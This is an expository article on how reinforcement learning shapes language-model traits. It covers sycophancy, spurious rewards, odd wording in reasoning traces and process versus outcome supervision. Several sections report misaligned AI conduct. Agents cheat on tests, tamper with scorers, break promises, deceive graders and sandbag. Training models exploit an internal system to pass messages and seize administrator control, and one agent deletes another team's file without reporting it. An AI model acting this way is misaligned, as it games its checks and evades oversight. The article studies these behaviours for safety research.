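Biologists can test whether a trait causes success by changing only that trait. In a 1982 study described by Soubki and colleagues, Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to the tails of male widowbirds, and these males attracted more mates. Soubki and colleagues present the long tail as a trait that does not itself cause fitness, although more mates would normally mean more offspring.

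Applying the same test to the hint experiment would mean forcing the model to copy the hint and checking whether its score rises. For a model that could only guess, copying a hint that is right half the time would double the score. Copying therefore raised the model's reward during training, and the update credited it correctly. Copying failed later because every hint at test time was wrong. A more accurate critic would have reinforced it too, perhaps faster.

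This makes the experiment a better example of a model learning a cue that is reliable in training and unreliable elsewhere than of a useless trait spreading alongside a useful one. Soubki and colleagues call the behavior "sycophancy", which suggests a wish to please the user, but the model may have just treated the hint as evidence. One of the five training templates attributed the hint to another person instead of the user.

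Such failures are also common elsewhere in reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They identify salient features as a driver of the agents' behaviour. A suggested answer is a salient feature of a short arithmetic prompt, and using it takes less work than computing the sum.

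A model's incentive to copy the hints would change with its ability. Responses in this experiment were limited to 16 tokens, and the instructions asked for a single letter, so the model had almost no room to work out the answer. A model that solved 95 percent of the questions unaided would earn less reward by copying in every condition. Training on hints that are usually wrong, or wrong in recognizable circumstances, could also teach a weaker model when to ignore them.

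### Features inside the model

In the second language model experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked internal features instead of text. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. To identify features, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, most of them inactive at any moment. A response's trait score was the highest activation of a given feature anywhere in the response.

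They trained only the layers after the one they measured, so a given response always had the same score and the equation's second term was zero. They chose 15 of the 32,768 features: five whose activity correlated with correct answers before training, five whose activity correlated with wrong answers, and five with almost no correlation. They did three training runs of 20 updates each.

Features that had correlated with correct answers generally became more active, and those that had correlated with wrong answers became less active. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, although accuracy kept improving after that. The neutral features stayed near their starting levels overall, with some temporary changes. The estimated and measured changes per update had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02.

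That agreement supports the measurement more than the theory. The Price equation is an identity, so with unlimited samples the two numbers would have to match no matter what caused the change. The experiment shows that a few hundred sampled responses are enough for a good estimate. This was not obvious, because probability ratios for whole responses can vary a great deal.

The direction of the changes is more informative, because the researchers chose the features before training. But they pooled all the responses when calculating the correlations, so a feature that is active on easy questions could correlate with correctness even if selection did not increase it. This may partly explain why features with similar correlations changed by different amounts.

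The researchers also did not interpret the features. Some of them may have tracked whether the model had learned to stop after solving the problem. The prompt contained four worked examples, and the checker read the last labelled answer in the response, so a base model that finished the problem and then invented another one could lose the reward for a correct solution. Learning to stop would take only a few updates, which would fit the early plateau, but confirming this explanation would require labelled features.

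### Separating the pressures

Calculating ω requires the updated model, which a developer could also sample to measure directly how often the trait appears. The equation also shows which responses gained probability and how much each contributed to the change. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe it as a method of accounting, not forecasting.

If flattery grows by 10 points during an update on mathematics, code and open-ended requests, the covariance gives the total increase but not how much of it came from each kind of task. It also does not distinguish growth caused by a reward that favours flattery from growth that is a side effect of shared weights.

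Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), announced on December 3, is about this problem. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, wrote it with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures on a trait. The researchers tested the framework across different reinforcement learning pipelines.

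Arguments about why a trait grows during training are mostly qualitative, and measurements from these experiments would let researchers compare and test them. A developer who knew which pressure made a misaligned trait more common could change that part of the training instead of penalizing the trait wherever it appears. A penalty might leave the pressure in place.

### Forecasting from the starting model

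The odds formula gives a simple way to forecast a trait's frequency, which is to convert its initial frequency to odds and multiply them once per update by an estimate of ω₁/ω₀, the strength with which training favours the trait. The forecast is exact if this ratio stays constant, but there are good reasons to expect it to change. Under GRPO, for example, a prompt stops contributing to the update once every attempt at it succeeds. In the feature experiment, the plateau after three to five updates would have made a constant-ratio forecast wrong. Soubki and colleagues write that real forecasts need further assumptions about how the policy and the trait develop together.

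The starting frequency also matters because the model learns from samples. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied this with small language models trained from scratch on 9 million puzzle games. In each game, the usual tool for an obstacle works 80 percent of the time unless the rule has changed, and then only an alternative tool works. After two failures in a row, switching is usually the better choice. The researchers controlled how often the model tried a timely switch by controlling how often the games showed one.

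They then trained the models with a version of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation. When the starting model switched often enough, training moved its choices towards the best policy. It switched more after two failures and less after one, when switching was still premature. But when a timely switch appeared in at most 1 in 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it with the standard budget. Training lowered the switch's already small probability by a quarter to a half, because it kept reinforcing the usual tool.

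Near this boundary, results were almost all or nothing. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine rules tested, 53 learned to switch on all nine, and 19 fell in between. In one run, the model never tried switching on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general skill from the other rules, which is a useful case of spread through shared weights.

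Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict which runs would succeed by calculating, before training, the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. If a single attempt does so with probability q, a group of N attempts contains at least one such success with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. Adding these probabilities over all the groups in a run gives the expected number.

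| Expected successful groups | Share of runs that learn to switch |
|---|---|
| about 10 | 1 in 10 |
| about 35 | 1 in 2 |
| about 80 | 9 in 10 |

The curve comes from 400 runs. It explains why larger groups did worse with the same total number of attempts. A second success in a group adds little, so a few large groups contain fewer useful lessons than many small ones. The curve also predicted that, with four or eight times the training budget, 15.1 of 20 runs would learn a switch that no run had learned before, and 15 did.

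This is a real forecast, but it covers only a behaviour that causes success, in models of 1.3 to 85 million parameters, and the threshold moves with changes to the learning rate, optimizer or model size. A useless habit does not have to lead to success itself, so it can grow as soon as the behaviour it accompanies starts to grow.

Larger training runs could reinforce much rarer behaviours. Each run in the hint experiment used 12,800 responses. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports more than 100 million attempts over four weeks for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, and capabilities were still improving as training continued. A behaviour that succeeds once in a million attempts would succeed about 100 times in such a run. If the threshold were close to that of the small puzzle models, training could reinforce the behaviour, although a test of the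 starting model with a few thousand samples would almost certainly miss it.

Some theoretical work tries to describe how the starting point shapes later growth. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which patterns that are already common gain the most. A commenter on *Physics of RL toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward* suggests that some motivations may improve their reward faster than others, which initial frequency and initial advantage don't capture. For example, reasoning explicitly about the reward might not help at first but could later lead a model to better strategies. A forecast based on the initial advantage of this reasoning would then underestimate its growth.

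Whether a trait grows also differs between models. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for reward-seeking, the tendency to care about what the grader likes instead of the intended task. It uses invented documents to teach a model what its grader and another authority each prefer, then checks which one the model tries to please. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the original effect. This was a course project on one model, but it is a reason not to assume a trait that grows in one training pipeline will grow in another.

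### When the score is random

A random score offers a sharper test of hitchhiking, because no trait can correlate with it except by chance. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with GRPO and several rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose as follows:

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
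|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

These rewards did little for models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Shao and colleagues therefore looked for something particular to the Qwen model and found that it often reasoned by writing code, without running it. Its answers were more accurate when it did this. The share of responses with code rose from 65 percent to more than 90 percent during training, even with the uninformative rewards.

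Random rewards do not favour code on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the growth in code use under random rewards to clipping, which biases updates towards text that was already common. Without clipping, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains. If this explanation is right, the update rule can give a trait a positive covariance with ω even when the trait has no covariance with the reward.

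Later work cast doubt on how much the model had learned. Wu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and found that it could often reproduce the rest word for word, so the problems had probably been in its training data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have seen, the model improved steadily with correct rewards but not with random ones.

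In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made a different objection, arguing that several studies of this kind had underestimated the models' accuracy before training. A model that already knows how to solve a problem can fail a test because of the prompt or the answer format. If training then fixes the format, the higher score looks like better reasoning.

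Neither objection fully explains why random rewards have an effect. A random score favours remembered answers or a particular format no more than it favours code, so clipping or chance still has to start the change. Given these objections, though, the gains on MATH-500 are evidence that training can bring out what a model already does, but poor evidence that training with a random score can teach it mathematics.

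Chance has a larger effect when the scorer changes along with the model. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a toy project in which Qwen3.5-2B rated its own answers from 0 to 9, without any criteria, and GRPO used those ratings as rewards. The questions were mostly about the model itself and about moral dilemmas. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompt order, but half used a slightly different request for the rating.

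Every run ended with different behavior. Some models claimed human-like feelings, one spoke like a party loyalist, and others produced strings of hyphenated words. Before training, the model had always denied having feelings. Many later checkpoints claimed to have them, but some of these answered yes to almost any question. Because the same weights write and rate the answers, a style that becomes slightly more common by chance may also start to receive higher ratings, and selection then makes it even more common. One model learned to include a rating in its answer, calling its own draft complete, well structured and worth "a full Band 10/10".

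## What developers report about released models

Reports on released models show which habits reach the public, but they are weaker evidence about causes than training experiments are. Because developers rarely repeat a full training run with one setting changed, these cases usually have no control group. Outsiders usually can't check how much credit a piece of text received, because developers of closed models seldom disclose their algorithm, let alone their value of lambda. Developers also choose which investigations to publish, so the published cases don't show how common each fault is.

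### Goblins in ChatGPT

The fullest account of this kind is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to add them to the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

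A bigger rise in mentions of the creatures with GPT-5.4 prompted a second investigation. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and the mentions were concentrated in one called "Nerdy". It accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. This was partly because the personality's instructions called for a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world.

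OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. In 76.2 percent of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the responses with those words.

OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly given particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures. The fault was therefore mainly in the reward, and even exact credit assignment would have reinforced the goblin metaphors. The audit does not show whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself or a playful tone that often came with it. Rescoring the same answers with "goblin" replaced by a plainer word would show which. If the reward favoured the tone, the word could have spread with it without any error in credit assignment.

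The habit of mentioning creatures then spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions in responses without those instructions rose by nearly the same proportion.

Shared weights could explain this, but OpenAI also gives a second explanation. It used some of the model's own responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. Imitation raises the probability of every token in an example, including tokens that never helped the score. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also mentioned frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate.

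OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress them. OpenAI has not reported how much of the spread came from shared weights and how much from recycled responses. To separate the two effects, it would have to train a model with the reward but without the recycled examples.

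### Odd wording in reasoning traces

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, describe a different change in vocabulary. They followed part of the training of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, before any safety training. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare in its reasoning traces at first and became more frequent. In a growing share of cases, these words referred to someone or something outside the test scenario that might be scoring or monitoring the model. The model also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for almost anything to do with safety or testing. In five alignment tests, it used that name more often than "OpenAI".

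The released o3's reasoning traces also contain long repetitions of words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" that serve no evident purpose. DeepSeek saw a related problem in R1-Zero, which mixed languages within a trace. Researchers disagree about how unreadable the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ are, but they tend to regard o3's as the strangest.

Misattributed credit is one possible cause of odd text in reasoning traces. Meta's developers noticed that gibberish in a code model's traces usually lowered the reward and became rarer early in training, but could return later when some successful responses happened to contain it. Training doesn't reinforce useless text on average, so misattributed credit can explain the gibberish only together with another factor, such as random drift, clipping or a biased critic. The vestigial reasoning hypothesis proposes instead that the odd text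 once helped the model and then stopped mattering.

The words may also be a private vocabulary that helps the model. A reward for correct answers does nothing to keep a trace readable, and "watchers" acquired a consistent meaning, which a random filler word would be unlikely to do. But a consistent meaning doesn't prove that the new word raised the score, since "monitors" might have worked just as well.

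Other stages of training also affect traces. The long repetitions in o3's traces are largely absent before its safety training, in which OpenAI trained it to imitate example traces, so they seem to come mostly from that stage. Training can also make traces more readable. DeepSeek trained R1 on readable examples before reinforcement learning, partly to fix the problems of R1-Zero. A readable trace from a released model is therefore poor evidence of what outcome-only rewards do by themselves.

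Deleting the odd text to see whether accuracy falls gives a result that is hard to interpret, because the model may do worse only because the shortened trace is unlike anything it would write. Paraphrasing disturbs the trace less, and models have sometimes recovered their performance when researchers paraphrased the unreadable passages. Those passages apparently had some useful content that ordinary words could express as well. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly. Mixing languages may have helped a little, but any additional reward can pull training away from accuracy, which could also explain the drop.

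This is the only case here in which misattributed credit is a serious possible explanation, and the evidence does not establish it. OpenAI has not disclosed whether o3's training used a critic, and a single training run isn't enough to distinguish random drift from a steady push. If the vocabulary helped the model, the credit was correct and the reward didn't account for readability.

### Reasoning about the grader

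The new words in o3's traces often referred to grading. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that comes from outside the scenario's story. Metagaming became more common in both capability and alignment tests. In one test it rose steadily while the traces stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise.

During a stage of training that included no alignment tests, the share of o3's traces on such tests in which it reasoned that its alignment might be under test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. Successful reward hacking remained very rare in training during this stage, so it is unlikely that this reasoning increased because it helped the model cheat. Guessing what a hidden test will check can also help a model do the task properly. If that is why the reasoning increased, training scored the work correctly and credited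 reasoning that had helped, but the habit spread to situations where developers did not want it.

The later safety training had uneven effects:

| Test | Measure | Late checkpoint, before safety training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records to avoid penalties | Metagaming | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Falsifying records to avoid penalties | Misaligned actions | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Scoring low on purpose to avoid restrictions | Metagaming | 23.5% | 54.5% |
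| Scoring low on purpose to avoid restrictions | Misaligned actions | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The improvement on the first test could mean that o3 learned to act well for good reasons, or that it stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. A comment on the forum post *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes OpenAI's observation that reasoning about reward also increased when more capabilities training followed safety training. OpenAI had not investigated this in depth.

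A model can act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning them, so its written reasoning is an unreliable measure of their influence. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed the model's beliefs and observed how it behaved. This is the OpenAI and Apollo Research test whose original effect did not appear in Olmo 3. They applied it to four checkpoints of the same o3 run, again without safety training, so the results do not describe the released model.

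The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks. One copy learned, for example, that OpenAI's grader rewards single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The other learned the reverse. The preferences had to conflict because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users share it, and follow it to please them. The documents described what each party wanted but never how a model behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

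Take any feature of the output, such as single quotation marks. Let p be how often it appears when the copy believes that the grader wants it, and q how often it appears when the copy believes that the grader wants the opposite. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

The gap, averaged over 14 coding tests and three features of coding style, rose during training for every pairing that included the grader. It changed comparatively little for pairings of other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

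The most worrying result came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then found that it couldn't complete the task without it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises when the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
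|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader rewarded finishing did not make it much less honest. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped the behaviour. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate, possibly because they all drew attention to honesty.

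*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, gives an example that needed no invented documents. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even numbers. The late checkpoint reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

To check the method, the researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please a known party. The method correctly identified the versions trained to please the grader and OpenAI's leadership. For the version trained to please users, it gave the expected result on short Python tasks but slightly favoured the grader on the other three tests. The unmodified model already leaned towards the grader, and training had instilled the preference for pleasing users less firmly than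 the other two preferences.

The researchers also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to hack their rewards, this time using the unmodified models as a control. On one coding feature, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5. This supports the claim that training on faulty scores can make a model more responsive to its grader in general.

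The o3 result has no such control. Højmark and colleagues suspect that outcome-based reinforcement learning is the main cause of the rise. None of the alternatives they examined, including the possibility that later checkpoints absorb documents better, adequately explained it. But they had only one run and no version of o3 trained with another kind of reward, so they could not separate the effect of scoring only outcomes from that of reinforcement learning in general.

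Reward-seeking, like metagaming, seems to be mainly a case of spread. Trying to satisfy the grader does raise the score, so an accurate algorithm would credit it. This causes problems when the model meets a situation where what the grader would reward differs from what the developer wants. If the grader also makes mistakes during training, those scoring errors can reinforce reward-seeking further.

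### Cheating in current models

Cheating that passes a faulty check is the clearest scoring fault, because the cheating earns the reward. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a case at OpenAI in which training continued while the models cheated. For more than two months, the models exploited an internal software system, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It patched the flaws and resumed training, but within days the models had found a new way to communicate through the same system. Rogero writes that training reinforced this behaviour. That is plausible, but there was no parallel run without the exploits for comparison.

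Rogero reports that in Anthropic's experiments, models that learned to hack their rewards also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable reduced the spread from hacking to these other behaviours, although it did not fix the faulty grader.

The latest comparison of current models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. It gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, an agent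 that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

The rates in the table below for both GPT-6.2 models and both Gemini 4 models come from the tracker's front page. The others come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same results.

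| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Capable models can evidently be trained without frequent cheating. The rates don't show what developers whose models cheat less did differently. They may have repaired their graders, penalized cheating or trained on more varied tasks, and their models may also cheat less when a task looks like a test. That last possibility is worth taking seriously because, in the o3 study, the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted the grader would reward.

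Other tests have found much more cheating. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. The models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating, so 37.1 percent of the passes involved a cheat. The models typically cheated by looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the test's own files.

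Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Four models cheated more under such instructions. Some of the remaining cheating moved from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure, so a check for only one method could have missed it.

More capable models don't consistently cheat more. Rogero cites three comparisons. In two of them, more capable models generally cheated more, except for GPT models in one and Claude models in the other. In the third, more capable models cheated less.

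A model's cheating rate can also change without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. The rate was 94 percent among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, and 34 percent among those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected.

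## Experiments that compare scoring the steps with scoring the result

A check on the final result cannot catch bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. Process supervision addresses this by scoring the reasoning steps. Developers can generate many answers to a problem and use the step scores to pick one, which leaves the model unchanged. They can also train the model on the scores, but the model may then learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Most of the serious failures of step scoring come from training.

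### How often right answers come from wrong reasoning

How often correct answers come with wrong reasoning depends heavily on what counts as wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Physicists and language models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16 percent) contained an error, but the error undermined the argument for the answer in only 2 (1.3 percent). The other 22 contained mistakes that the model made while exploring or later repaired, false side remarks, or slips that did not affect the result.

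In one of the two serious cases, the model had to say whether a resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is placed on a violin's bridge. It answered "down" because the amplitude falls, but amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency also falls, so the answer was correct.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) instead examined whether a solution used the reasoning the problem was supposed to test. They counted guessing, numerical search and recalling a likely answer as shortcuts. On competition and frontier problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, a panel of language models found shortcuts in 8.2 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers, 21.0 percent of GPT-5.5's, 23.7 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's and 44.1 percent of the older GPT-4.1's.

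These figures could be too high for most of the models, although Ren and colleagues call them lower bounds. On an expert-labelled sample, the panel missed 39 percent of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the sound solutions. If those error rates held for every model, the panel would overstate any true rate below about 30 percent.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives rates of 13.8 percent for GPT-5 and 48 percent for o4-mini. Neither rate is typical, because the 32 questions used were chosen for the fact that another model's correct answers to them all rested on false reasoning.

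### The first comparison

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer, using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model at DeepMind. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a correct answer came with at least one wrong step. For the second measure, people checked 200 solutions with correct final answers per model.

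Under outcome supervision, the model learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer, while under process supervision it imitated solutions written by people. The researchers also trained two reward models, called scorers in the table below. One learned from step labels, which people made by marking the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions. The other learned only from final results and predicted, after each step, whether the answer would be right. Each trained model then wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a scorer chose among them.

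| Training | Choice of answer | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome-trained scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome-trained scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Step-trained scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |
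| Imitation, then outcome-trained scorer | Outcome-trained scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then step-trained scorer | Step-trained scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Scoring the steps and scoring the result led to similar numbers of wrong final answers, and scoring the result needed far less labelling. But the model trained on final answers made many more reasoning errors. The reasoning error rates are rough, and the best model's rate ranged from 0 to 6.8 percent depending on whether both raters or only one had to find a mistake.

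The abstract reports a fall in reasoning errors from 14.0 to 3.4 percent. The 14.0 percent is the error rate of an earlier model, Google's PaLM, not of an outcome-supervised model in the same experiment. The model with the 3.4 percent error rate first imitated human solutions and was then trained using the outcome-trained scorer, so it needed no human labels on its own steps.

That scorer seems to have learned to check steps by itself. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85 percent of the time but matched the final results, which it was trained on, only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in domains other than mathematics, where a bad step can help the result. For example, an assistant might raise its satisfaction ratings by manipulating users.

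The table combines the effects of training and of choosing among answers. When the models gave one answer per problem, 41.1 percent of answers were wrong after imitation alone. Further training reduced this to 35.0 percent with final answers, 34.4 percent with the step-trained scorer and 31.2 percent with the outcome-trained scorer. Step labels gave no clear advantage in training, though the step-trained scorer had few examples to learn from. All these models trained by imitating selected text, without PPO or GRPO, so the experiment did not test how those algorithms assign credit.

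### Choosing among finished answers

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) studied only the choice among answers and did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote them. The researchers collected 800,000 human labels on steps in solutions to MATH problems and used them to train a step-scoring model. They scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. The step-scoring model picked a correct answer for 78.2 percent of the test problems. Its lead over a reward model trained on outcomes grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

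On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the step-scoring model reached 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome-trained model and 61.3 percent for majority voting.

The researchers had trained the two reward models on different sets of solutions, so they ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. To make labelling cheap, they used the large step-scoring model in place of human labellers. They trained three series of these smaller models on the same solutions, with different labels for each series. The table shows how each labelling method would ideally treat a solution in which two mistakes cancel out and the final answer is right.

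| Source of the label | Label |
|---|---|
| Check of the final answer | Right |
| Large model's verdict on the whole solution | Wrong |
| Large model's verdict on each step | Wrong, with the first mistake marked |

The first two rows are both outcome supervision because each solution gets a single label. Step labels worked best for choosing from up to 500 solutions, at every amount of training data. Whole-solution verdicts did noticeably better than final-answer checks.

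The gap between the two outcome baselines, answer checks and whole-solution verdicts, comes from solutions wrongly labeled as correct, which is a fault in the score. Only the remaining gap, between whole-solution verdicts and step labels, comes from knowing where the mistake is. Comparing step labels only with answer checks combines the two gaps and overstates the value of locating errors.

Lightman and colleagues consider the whole-solution verdict the more relevant baseline because MATH arguably exaggerates the problem of right answers reached by wrong reasoning. But this baseline favors outcome supervision, since the model giving the verdicts was trained on step labels.

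Outcome scoring did slightly better than step scoring on two other tasks. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, had reward models choose from 100 finished answers by a 7-billion-parameter model. The outcome-trained reward model scored 71.9 percent on GSM8K, and the step-trained one scored 70.8 percent. On the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, they scored 95.3 and 93.3 percent, respectively.

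The two methods differed more when the reward model had to decide which unfinished solutions to continue. Yu, Gao and Wang prove that, given enough data, a reward model trained on final results learns to estimate the value of an unfinished solution, as a critic does. Step labels show only whether the work so far is correct, and a correct step can still be useless. With the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, the step 4 − 3 = 1 is correct, but it leaves 1, 1 and 2, which cannot make 24.

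Labels that required a step only to be correct agreed with labels that also required it to be helpful 98.6 percent of the time in GSM8K, but only 56.9 percent in the Game of 24. Step scoring guided the search as well as outcome scoring did on GSM8K, but failed in the Game of 24. In that game, a reward model trained on the labels that also required helpfulness learned faster than the outcome-trained model, but the outcome-trained model eventually caught up.

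The same distinction matters in training, because a step judge can give full marks to a correct restatement of the question even when the restatement's true advantage is zero.

### Step scores derived from results

Later methods estimate how useful a step is without human labels. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) uses restarts to label each step. In a PPO experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, these step scores raised accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9 to 84.1 percent, while an outcome-trained reward model raised it to 81.8 percent. On MATH, the step scores raised accuracy from 28.6 to 33.0 percent, while the outcome-trained reward model raised it to 31.3 percent.

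*Math-Shepherd* scores the position a step leads to, so an empty remark in a promising solution still gets a high score. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) instead scores how much the step changes the chance of success. It measures this change with a separate model, the prover, which tries to finish the solution from before and after the step. If the model in training were its own prover, the extra reward would on average only repeat what the outcome gradient already contains. A very strong prover wouldn't help either, because it could recover from almost any step, so its chance of success would be about the same after a good step as after a bad one.

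In reinforcement learning, this method needed one-sixth to one-fifth as many samples as an outcome-trained reward model and was over 6 percent more accurate.

Progress scores amount to the final score plus potential-based shaping, where the potential is the prover's chance of success. The best policy is therefore the same whichever fixed model serves as the prover, and padding adds nothing to the total.

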